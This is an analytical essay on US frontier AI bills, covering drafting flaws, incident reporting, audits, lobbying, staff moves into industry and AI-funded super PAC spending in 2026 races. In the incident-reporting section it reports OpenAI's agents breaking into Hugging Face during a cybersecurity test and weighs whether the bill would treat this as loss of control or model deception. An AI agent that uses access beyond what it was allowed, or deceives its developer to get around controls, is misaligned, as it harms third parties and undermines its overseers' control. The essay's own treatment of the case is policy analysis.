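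Replacing the measure wouldn't be simple either. Kaplan considers limiting AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems.

### Two small words in the money tests

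The bills put most of their duties on large developers to spare small companies. California and New York set the threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act measures both revenue and AI spending over three years. It classifies a developer as large if it has revenue of more than $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI, and as very large if it has revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

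Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, defended linking the rules to investment, arguing that this leaves startups alone. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted his view that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Spending is a sensible way to identify them, since training a frontier model is expensive even if no one buys it.

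The two figures are joined by "and", so a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose investors give a new company $20 billion to build the most capable model in the world, and it sells nothing for three years. Without revenue, it would be neither large nor very large, so it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover too many companies, including any with $50 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model. It would be better to drop the revenue test and keep the spending test.

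The definition of "affiliate" has a worse fault. Developers must add their affiliates' revenue and spending to their own, so that a company can't avoid the rules by splitting itself up. California's law, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The federal bill covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a parent company owns its AI laboratory directly.

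A court might well read the clause sensibly, but a developer with good lawyers could spend a year arguing for a different reading. Someone seems to have reworded a sound state definition and accidentally dropped the word "directly".

The bill shows other signs of haste. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter. They cite the definition of a frontier model, number 12, as "subsection (l)" and the definition of very large developers, number 22, as "subsection (v)". Each letter's position in the alphabet matches the definition's number, so the drafters probably changed the letters to numbers and forgot to update the references. The published text is time-stamped the day before the bill was introduced.

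The bill contains these slips even though Obernolte has a master's degree in AI. Knowing how developers train models doesn't keep a drafter from leaving out "directly". An experienced committee lawyer would be more likely to catch the omission, and the committee would normally correct it at markup.

### Reporting incidents, and the bill from outside the committees

Deadlines for reporting an incident vary widely. The California Legislature's *SB 53* allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. New York allows 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

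A short deadline lets officials warn other companies while an attack is still going on, but early reports are often wrong. The federal bill handles this fairly well by letting developers amend a report later, and by starting the deadline period only when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline. About a week before the FRONTIER Act's introduction, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It is unclear whether the company would have had to report this under the bill. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

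- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first two don't seem to fit, since the target was another company's platform and nobody has reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third might, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could argue that it was able to stop the agents at any time. The fourth excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception.

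After the incident, Subramanyam quickly asked for new language on containment to address a gap in the member's own bill, but the request had no effect without a markup.

Moran had already introduced a simpler bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in late June. It would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. Irwin called it the only legislation that would have forced OpenAI to be transparent about the attack. Irwin may have slightly underrated the FRONTIER Act, whose third category could have covered the break-in. But reports under that act would be confidential, and the public would see only anonymous annual totals.

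Moran wrote the bill before recruiting an AI specialist and without a seat on either of the main AI committees. This is some evidence that a committed member can identify an important gap with ordinary staff. In July he also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would revive a duty from SB 1047 by requiring leading developers to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models.

The ideas in the bills may get further than the bills themselves. At a conference in autumn 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer floated a proposal that combines parts of both, and Moran told Irwin he was looking at it. A member can supply text for a colleague's bill in this way, but Moran would get no credit for it in effectiveness scores.

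### What auditors would check

An auditor can check a developer against its own promises or against an outside standard. The FRONTIER Act does both.

The bill would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would pay a fee that did not depend on the result. A company can meet this duty, and an outsider can verify that it has. Because a developer that promised very little would otherwise pass easily, the bill has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, a power that SB 53 gives no one.

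Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would have the much harder job of judging whether their precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes easily. At 1 in 50, the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. No existing test can establish which estimate is right. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which some people would consider reasonable and others alarming.

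The licensing rules make up for some of this. Applicants must submit their methods in advance, and the Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete or if approved models turn out not to be acceptably safe. The risk of losing their licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict that the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft would not have. Verifiers would still depend on the companies they judge for their fees. The Government Accountability Office would report on the verifiers' independence each year.

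The bill contradicts itself about what officials may see. One clause lets the Under Secretary see only a redacted version of an audit report. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If an official requested the full report under the second clause, the developer's lawyers would presumably cite the first to refuse.

### The bills against the four tests

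The ratings below are judgements, and a reader who cares more about innovation or about catastrophe could change several of them. The Illinois rating covers only the audit clause, which distinguishes it from the other bills. The New York row describes the law after the governor's changes.

| Bill | Do definitions fit? | Can developers comply and outsiders check? | Can officials enforce it? | Can officials update it? |
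| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Partly: above 10^26 operations and $100 million, so it missed cheaper models | Partly: yearly audits, but courts would decide what "reasonable care" means | Mostly: incident reports within 72 hours and suits by the attorney general | Yes: an agency could reset the computing threshold from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Partly: 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly: publish a framework and follow it, but no audit | Weakly: up to $1 million per violation, with little outside evidence | Weakly: a department can only recommend changes |
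| RAISE Act | Partly: most duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly: publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Partly: registration, and up to $1 million for a first violation | Unclear: a new state office reports on the industry each year |
| SB 315 | – | Mostly: annual independent audits from 2028 | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Weakly: "affiliate" omits direct ownership, and a company without revenue is never "large" | Partly: a clear audit, but an unmeasurable test of benefits against risk | Mostly: up to $1 million a day, plus emergency orders | Partly: officials review framework rules yearly but can only raise thresholds |

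The FRONTIER Act is strongest on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to persuade a court first.

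It is less certain whether the new office could do all this. It would start without an Under Secretary and have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules. Trahan's summary mentions no appropriation, and the fees in the registration clause cover only the cost of registration.

California's fines look small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would bring in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in about 18 hours. The law probably relies more on embarrassment than on fines. If a developer publishes a framework and then ignores it, employees have something specific to report, and the law protects them when they do.

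### Wrong in aim, or too weak?

Even perfect drafting would not win over many of the bills' opponents. A common view in the industry is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop it, because a general-purpose model can do harm in ways its maker can't foresee. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly on the ground that rules for frontier models should come from Congress. Obernolte's office similarly presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

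Others want Congress to do less. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says the members arriving in January have an appetite for heavy-handed rules, but sees President Trump's power to veto them as a chance for a light-touch law. If Londono is right about the politics, the next federal bill will need either the president's approval or two-thirds of both chambers. That requirement would probably affect the bill's contents more than the quality of anyone's staff would.

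Safety groups mostly complain that bills lose their strongest parts on the way to becoming law, and they have a fair amount of evidence. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California dropped the shutdown duty, the yearly audit and the duty of reasonable care. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation by 90%. Carson told Roll Call that the June federal draft takes the existing floor of state law and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought the draft did too little to justify overriding the states.

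The federal FRONTIER Act would be stronger than state law for the biggest companies, which would face licensed verifiers and emergency orders. It would be weaker for some others. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need a safety framework under California law but not under the federal bill. If preemption works as Trahan's summary describes, California could no longer require one.

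A weaker bill can do better on the four tests. SB 53 is easier to comply with than SB 1047 because publishing a document is easier than exercising reasonable care. SB 53 does better because its requirements are clearer, but the tests don't measure the protection that California gave up to get that clarity.

### What five bills can and can't separate

Nearly all of these five bills had both a champion and experts, but a fair test of the two routes would need some bills with only a champion and others with only experts. The bills also differ in state, year and ambition, and five would be too few to adjust for those differences even if someone could measure soundness precisely.

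Wiener's two bills come closest to a controlled comparison. They shared an author, a governor, two of three outside backers and a threshold of 10^26 operations. The second also had an expert panel behind it, and it became law. But it required much less of developers, and Newsom would have found it awkward to reject advice from a panel he had set up. The panel may have helped as much by giving him a reason to sign as by improving the text. Of the panel's suggestions, the law was weakest on independent assessment and adjustable thresholds, even though SB 1047 had included both in some form.

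Bores had more technical training than Wiener, which seems to have produced a better definition, at least on distillation. But his training gave him no power over the governor, who would sign the bill only if it was rewritten.

The FRONTIER Act has two committed sponsors, one with an AI degree, but it still has basic drafting faults. It also has the most carefully designed oversight of the five bills. The same people are probably responsible for both, but nobody outside the two sponsors' offices knows which clauses came from members, aides, lobbyists or California.

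The clearest example of good text without a champion is the national biotechnology commission's pair of draft bills on Congress's own technical advice, which had no sponsor when the commission published them. The comparison is loose because these bills don't regulate frontier developers, but they had not reached even the first stage of the process. Moran's incident bill had reached that stage with the support of one determined member and an aide who also covered other subjects.

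## Industry influence through jobs, contacts and information

An aide who helps write a frontier AI bill this year may be looking for a job next year, and the companies the bill would regulate are hiring people who know government. Political scientists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people between legislative jobs and jobs in lobbying or industry. This movement can affect a bill even if no company offers a job in return for a favour. An aide may avoid annoying a likely employer, or may ask a former colleague who now lobbies what a clause would do.

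Most lobbyists who come from government are former congressional aides. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* cites a count of 4,733 lobbyists with government experience who filed reports between 1998 and 2014. About 78% had been congressional aides and 7.5% members of Congress. But Congress has far more aides than members, so these shares don't show that the staff route is more exposed to the revolving door. In Wirsching's own data, which cover 2001 to 2016, about one full-time aide in 13 became a registered lobbyist. Among members who left office between 1998 and 2004, the figure was 43%, according to Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress*. Relying on elected champions would therefore not prevent moves into lobbying, because champions who lose their seats may also need jobs.

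### What a former aide has to sell

A former aide can offer lobbying clients policy knowledge, skill at moving bills, or access to old colleagues. AI specialists in Congress are obvious hires for clients who mainly want knowledge, but a well-connected generalist is worth more to those who mainly want access.

The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the effect of lobbyists' access from that of other things they offer, such as expertise. They tracked the revenue that former Senate aides generated as lobbyists, and looked at what happened when the senator they had once worked for left office. When that happens, a lobbyist loses a contact in the Senate but still knows as much about a subject such as health policy.

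Lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24% when a senator they were connected to left the Senate, according to *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. At that rate, a lobbyist who had been bringing in $400,000 a year would bring in about $304,000. The drop was sudden and lasting, and it did not continue an earlier decline.

Senators often leave when their party is losing ground, which could also hurt a lobbyist from that party. The economists therefore looked separately at a small group of unexpected departures and found that revenue fell sharply there too. This is good evidence that clients pay for access. The remaining 76% of revenue could reflect lobbyists' knowledge or their contacts who are still in Congress.

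In *Cashing In On Connections*, the political scientist Joshua McCrain counted the people who had once shared a congressional office with a lobbyist and still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the job. His model predicts that a lobbyist with 128 such contacts will bring in $155,000 more in a year than one with 70, or roughly $2,700 for each extra contact. The published study, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concluded that these contacts are the main reason some former aides are worth more than others.

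McCrain's comparison is weaker evidence than a senator's sudden exit, because an aide's unusual ability may explain both the contacts and the clients. Still, both studies suggest that a lobbying firm would pay more for a veteran legislative director than for a technologist who spent ten months in the same office. AI developers that hire their own policy staff may have different priorities. Ban, Palmer and Schneer (2019) write in *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* that the reasons clients value congressional experience are still debated.

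Firms can also gain when their people move into government. Egerod and McCrain found that a lobbying firm's revenue rises by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, after one of its lobbyists leaves for a government job. Contacts in congressional offices were worth more than contacts in executive agencies. A legislature that recruits from industry may therefore give the recruit's former employer a valuable contact, even if the recruit does nothing improper.

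### Auditioning for the next job

These studies measure what former congressional aides earn, but how aides behave while they still work for Congress is a bigger worry for anyone drafting an AI bill.

Shepherd and You (2019) argue in *Exit Strategy* that aides who hope to lobby use their time in Congress to show off their legislative skills. They assembled data on everyone who worked for a member or committee between 2001 and 2014 and identified 4,520 who later became lobbyists. They compared the output of members who employed future lobbyists with that of members who didn't.

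Members with future lobbyists on their staff were more productive, especially in those aides' last terms in Congress. They also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects clients most often pay lobbyists to work on, and gave lobbying firms more access to their offices.

Lerner (2019), in *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry*, describes one of the paper's examples, Representative John Carter of Texas. In 2003–05 Carter employed four staffers who later became lobbyists, and in 2005–07 he employed two. His committee posts hardly changed, but he sponsored four bills instead of seven and his effectiveness score fell. His record illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence for it, since he is only one member.

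The simplest alternative explanation is that lobbying firms hire the best aides, who would have been productive anyway. The effect is stronger in an aide's final term, which is evidence against this, because talent shouldn't increase just before someone leaves. But an aide who happens to have a very good term may get a job offer and leave because of it. Kao and Ji's finding that more productive aides leave Congress sooner is consistent with either explanation.

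The prospect of a lobbying job may make aides work harder, which is good for the member and perhaps for the public, but it may also skew what they work on. If AI companies are hiring, ambitious aides have a reason to take on AI bills, and Congress may get more of them. To impress a future employer, an aide might write a strict bill that passes or quietly soften a bill's audit clause. Shepherd and You's measures can't distinguish between the two.

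### What aides believe about voters

Lobbyists also influence aides by giving them information, including information about what voters want. A member who thinks voters oppose AI safety rules will hesitate to push for them, so a mistake about public opinion can reduce even a well-drafted bill's chances of passing.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested how well senior aides know their constituents. In August 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and 101 people in 91 offices answered, a response rate of 9.6%. Each aide estimated what share of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared these guesses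 with estimates of local opinion based on large surveys.

The aides estimated public support poorly for all five policies. About 91% underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for carbon limits. Working for a member in a close race generally made little difference, and longer service in Congress didn't help.

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and other mass-membership groups, made larger errors. So did those whose bosses received a larger share of their campaign money from the affected industries. These are correlations, and a member sympathetic to business may hire aides who already think the district is conservative and who then talk to business groups. Most of the business groups in the survey also leaned conservative, so the researchers couldn't tell whether commerce or ideology mattered more.

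They also ran two small experiments. In one, they asked aides how many statements on a list were true of them, without asking which ones. Half the aides saw an extra statement saying they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given money to their member. Aides with the longer list agreed with 0.45 more statements on average, which implies that about 45% had developed a new perspective this way.

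The method makes it easier for aides to admit something embarrassing, but it doesn't test whether the money changed anyone's mind. The aides might have found the same argument just as persuasive from a group that gave nothing. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from slightly below zero to about 98%.

In the other experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied who had sent them.

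| Imagined sender | Aides who thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents |
| --- | --- |
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
| Ordinary constituents | 34% |
| Members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 29% |

Because the senders varied at random, this is evidence that aides treat a company's employees as more typical of the public. But each group contained only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. Aides were also not clearly more likely to tell their boss about the employees' letters than about letters from ordinary constituents. The experiment shows one way a company could mislead an office about its voters, but not how often this happens.

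The survey is ten years old and AI wasn't one of its five issues, but the same mistake could easily occur with AI. A company building a data centre can ask hundreds of local workers to write to their representative, while the people who would benefit from safety testing don't know that they are the ones who would benefit.

Information about what companies want can be just as hard to interpret. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. An aide can learn from such an email that the company supports legislation, but not whether it would accept an auditor it hadn't chosen.

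### Moves between government and AI companies

OpenAI has recruited widely from government and politics. In January 2026 it hired Ann O'Leary, Governor Newsom's former chief of staff, as vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). O'Leary had been at a law firm since 2021, so she had left the governor's office years before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or signed SB 53.

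Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies as a White House adviser, said in June that he would lead a new OpenAI team on frontier policy and the company's internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists others who came from the Defense Department and from the Commerce Department office that funds chip factories.

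In September OpenAI hired three more people for state policy, with ties to both parties. One was Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and a daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Her job covers the Northeast, where New York is about to start enforcing the RAISE Act. Other companies can't easily match that kind of family contact, though it is not evidence of influence over a bill.

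Party ties can also cause problems for a company. Anthropic hired several former Biden officials, which annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to Varnham O'Regan, a reporter for The Information. Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job but instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

None of these recruits went straight from drafting bills for a member of Congress to an AI company, so their careers reveal little about how aides behave. Their careers do suggest that AI companies will pay for people who know government, even if they have no engineering background. LegiStorm's count of moves from Congress into lobbying covers every industry, so it can't show how many people went to work on AI.

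People also move from industry to Congress. Six AI fellows joined five senators' offices and the Senate Banking Committee from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors*. They were technical advisers, so Egerod and McCrain's estimate for lobbying firms doesn't apply to them directly. But a fellow's former colleagues at Google will have a contact in the Senate if they want to explain a problem with a clause.

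Max Moran's count of the big technology companies' lobbyists covers every issue they work on, including tax and antitrust, so the number working on frontier AI may be much smaller. But even a few dozen would be a lot when House members employ almost no aides who work only on AI.

The pay gap is hard to measure, but Horizon's top salary for new fellows gives a rough idea of what it takes to attract an experienced specialist. It is more than $190,000, well over twice the median pay of a House legislative assistant. McCrain found that congressional pay had been falling after adjusting for inflation, which makes an outside offer more attractive each year.

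### Does expertise protect an aide?

Someone who has tested AI models should be harder to mislead about them, but may still miss legal flaws in a bill. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, specialists took only days to find the clauses that would have made a model harder to stop. Several of those specialists were lawyers, and the flaws concerned courts and preemption. An engineer might have caught a useless safety test but not noticed that the bill lacked a right to suspend a model.

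Technical knowledge is also unlikely to correct aides' mistakes about what voters think. In the 2016 survey, aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions. On each issue, the average error differed by 17 to 36 percentage points between aides who supported the policy and aides who opposed it. An AI specialist who fears catastrophe, or who dismisses that fear, may also wrongly assume that constituents agree.

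The evidence that expertise makes aides easier to hire away is somewhat stronger, but still indirect. Fong and colleagues' theory suggests that it does, though they didn't study AI. The lobbying studies suggest that contacts are worth more than expertise, and a technical aide who stays long enough to build contacts in Congress would have both to offer an employer.

An engineer who can go back to writing software depends less on lobbyists' goodwill than an aide who has only contacts to offer an employer. This is consistent with Zwetsloot's observation that some fellows from AI companies were critical of their old employers, although fellowship programmes may attract people who were already unhappy with those companies.

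A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether expertise protects aides against bad advice. Researchers could give technical aides and generalists the same draft clause with a hidden flaw, and randomly tell each aide that it came from a developer, an advocacy group or another office. The share of each group that spotted the flaw would measure how hard that group is to mislead, and comparing the results by stated source would show whom aides trust too readily. Finding out whether the same people later went to work for developers would take several more years.

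### What the safeguards do

The main legal safeguard is a cooling-off period, which Congress strengthened in 2007. For one year after leaving, a senior House aide may not contact the member or committee they worked for, and a senior Senate aide may not contact any Senate office. The rules cover only aides who earn at least 75% of a member's salary. Members have been paid $174,000 since 2009, so the threshold is $130,500.

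Most of the people who draft bills earn less than that, judging by the Congressional Research Service's medians.

| Job | Median pay | Covered at that pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House legislative assistant | $80,110 | No |
| House legislative director | $122,657 | No |
| House chief of staff | $190,046 | Yes |
| House committee chief counsel | $194,982 | Yes |

A legislative director who wrote a frontier AI bill could therefore take a job with a developer and call their old office the next day. The rule fits fellows even less well because their pay comes from outside Congress.

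Aides paid close to the pay threshold for the lobbying ban also seem to avoid crossing it. Wirsching found about 18% more aides just below the threshold than just above it after 2007, but no such gap before. One aide reportedly turned down part of a raise, telling the boss, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban." Aides whose pay fell from above the threshold to below it were two to three percentage points more likely to become lobbyists that year, compared with an average rate of 1.5%.

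Aides whose salaries had fallen below the ban's threshold also earned their firms more in the first year, an estimated $215,000 per lobbyist, compared with $98,000 for those under the ban. The advantage largely disappeared once the ban would have expired. Aides who took a pay cut chose it, and some may already have had a job lined up, so the cut itself may not explain the higher revenue. But the timing suggests that clients were paying for the right to make contact.

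An earlier study of the 2007 rules by Cain and Drutman found that covered aides became less likely to turn lobbyist within a year than aides who earned slightly less. That comparison would exaggerate the rules' benefit if some aides were dropping below the salary threshold so they could lobby. Wirsching still thinks the rules may have slowed the revolving door somewhat, since only a small minority of aides dodged them.

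The ban would be harder to dodge if it depended on an aide's work instead of their salary. Congress could apply it to anyone who drafted or negotiated a bill regulating their next employer. A former aide could still advise a developer's lobbyists without contacting Congress personally. A fellowship programme could go further without waiting for Congress, by making fellows agree not to work for a frontier developer for a year afterwards. Some good candidates from AI companies would probably refuse.

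Disclosure has mixed effects. Covered aides must tell Congress within three business days when they start negotiating for a private job, which gives their office a chance to take them off bills that affect that employer. Congress also publishes the restrictions that apply to each departing official. Wirsching points out that lobbying firms can use those notices to see which former aides are under a ban. Nobody seems to have measured whether either disclosure changes what goes into a bill.

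Higher pay would reduce the temptation to leave, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Raising one legislative assistant from the median to $190,000 would cost about $110,000, or 8% of an average House office's payroll. Members might not spend extra money on such raises. When budgets shrank after 2010, median spending on legislative aides fell by nearly $90,000 per office, and Crosson and colleagues found that members protected constituent service and press staff. A fund reserved for technical salaries would avoid this problem. Higher pay would also bring more aides under the cooling-off rule, since a raise of about $8,000 would be enough to include the median legislative director.

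Longer careers would give Congress more veteran aides, who seem to make members more effective. The extra experience would not necessarily make aides better judges of public opinion, since experience made no difference in the 2016 survey. Each extra year also adds contacts, which raise the amount a lobbying firm would pay to hire the aide. Congress gains most from a long career if the aide stays until retirement or leaves for a job outside the industry.

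Having both parties' aides check a bill is a promising safeguard against bad information, though companies can hire from both parties. In the 2016 survey, every Democratic aide underestimated local support for repealing the Affordable Care Act and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it, so comparing estimates could have brought both closer to the truth. But most aides in both parties erred in the same direction on background checks for gun sales, and comparing estimates would only have made them more confident in their mistake.

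## Campaign money and the dependence it creates

A congressional aide may worry about pleasing a future employer, but a House member needs money for a campaign every two years. In 2025–26 federal law limited one person's gifts to a candidate to $3,500 per election but set no limit on gifts to super PACs, which can spend freely on elections but normally may not coordinate with candidates. AI executives, investors and staff funded super PACs on both sides of the argument over regulation. The candidates these groups fought over included Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who each wrote a state frontier AI law.

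### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers central Manhattan and is a Democratic stronghold, so the primary winner would probably replace the retiring Jerry Nadler, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, announced in November that it would target Bores. Janssen (2026) points out in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* that the governor had not yet signed the Act. By February the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, then put $450,000 into the race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York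 Congressional Race* (2026).

Both sides kept raising their spending. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), listed these sums a few weeks before the vote.

| Committee | Position on Bores | Spent so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm | Against | $4.17 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm | For | $3.01 million |
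| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million |

The final total was more than twice as high. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put Leading the Future's share at just over $8.1 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan's figure for Public First is about $15 million, perhaps because it counts more of the allied groups. By either figure, at least one and a half times as much AI money was spent supporting Bores as opposing him.

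On 23 June he came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. One race isn't enough evidence that attacks work better than praise. Without the $13 million he might have finished further back, and Manhattan Democrats had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to prefer one candidate over another. Congress mostly lost expertise. It will probably get a member who supports AI safety rules, but not one who has a computer science degree and has already taken a frontier AI bill through a legislature.

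Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". By that standard their spending failed. Bores was more positive, telling Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### Who paid

Leading the Future's main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave another $25 million, according to FEC records that Gage (2026) cites in *The AI factions*. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and some of the company's staff disagreed with them. Transformer's tracker lists 21 donations to Bores from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found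 the same split in OpenAI workers' political giving more broadly.

Public First's money is harder to trace. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. But a gift that pays for policy advertising still frees other money for campaigns. An independent tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists a further $30 million to the nonprofit from undisclosed sources. So the filings confirm that Anthropic and its staff are major backers of the network, but outsiders can't identify everyone who paid for the support for Bores.

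His other large backer was Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funds You Can Push Back. Larsen is also an Anthropic investor, and in June he pledged $3.5 million more, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's employees gave Bores's campaign $186,000 in 56 donations averaging about $3,300, close to the legal limit. Employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta together gave about $357,000, less than 3% of what the super PACs spent for him.

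### The seat that Scott Wiener won

Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up. His opponent in November was Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat whom Pelosi had endorsed. Chan conceded on 4 November, according to Torrez and Seldon (2026) in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

In *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, Zhou and Gilman (2026) used campaign filings to count at least $18 million in spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. AI groups supplied a large part of the $18 million. In October, Public First Action reportedly added $3 million in a single contribution. In *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, Zhou (2026) noted that this sum could exceed everything Chan's own campaign had raised.

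Wiener's campaign was also unusually close to one of its super PACs, Families for an Affordable San Francisco. The two shared staff, a fundraising consultant, a pollster and a headquarters, according to a Washington Sun report relayed by Political Wire's *Democrat Is Pushing the Limits of Super PAC Coordination* (2026). The Sun described this as testing the limits of the law rather than breaking it. The usual argument for letting super PACs raise unlimited sums is that they act independently of the candidate, which is hard to believe when the two organisations share an office.

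Chan made an issue of the money at a debate in October, questioning Wiener's independence, and he replied that he had actually regulated AI (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 before Public First existed, so its money can't have bought those bills, but it could still influence what he does next.

It is hard to say how much the money mattered. Wiener was a well-known state senator who had started early, and he might have won with half as much. Pho (2026) cautioned in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that he won't have much power over AI in Congress as a freshman.

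### The wider record in 2026

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 federal elections, by Gage's count from Transformer's tracker. Stan cites a different tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. In Gage's count, groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million and groups close to the industry's opponents of regulation spent $27.9 million, though much of the money spent by the groups that want stronger rules also came from the industry.

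| Network | What it wants | Results in the general election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI industry money a liability | All the candidates they attacked lost |

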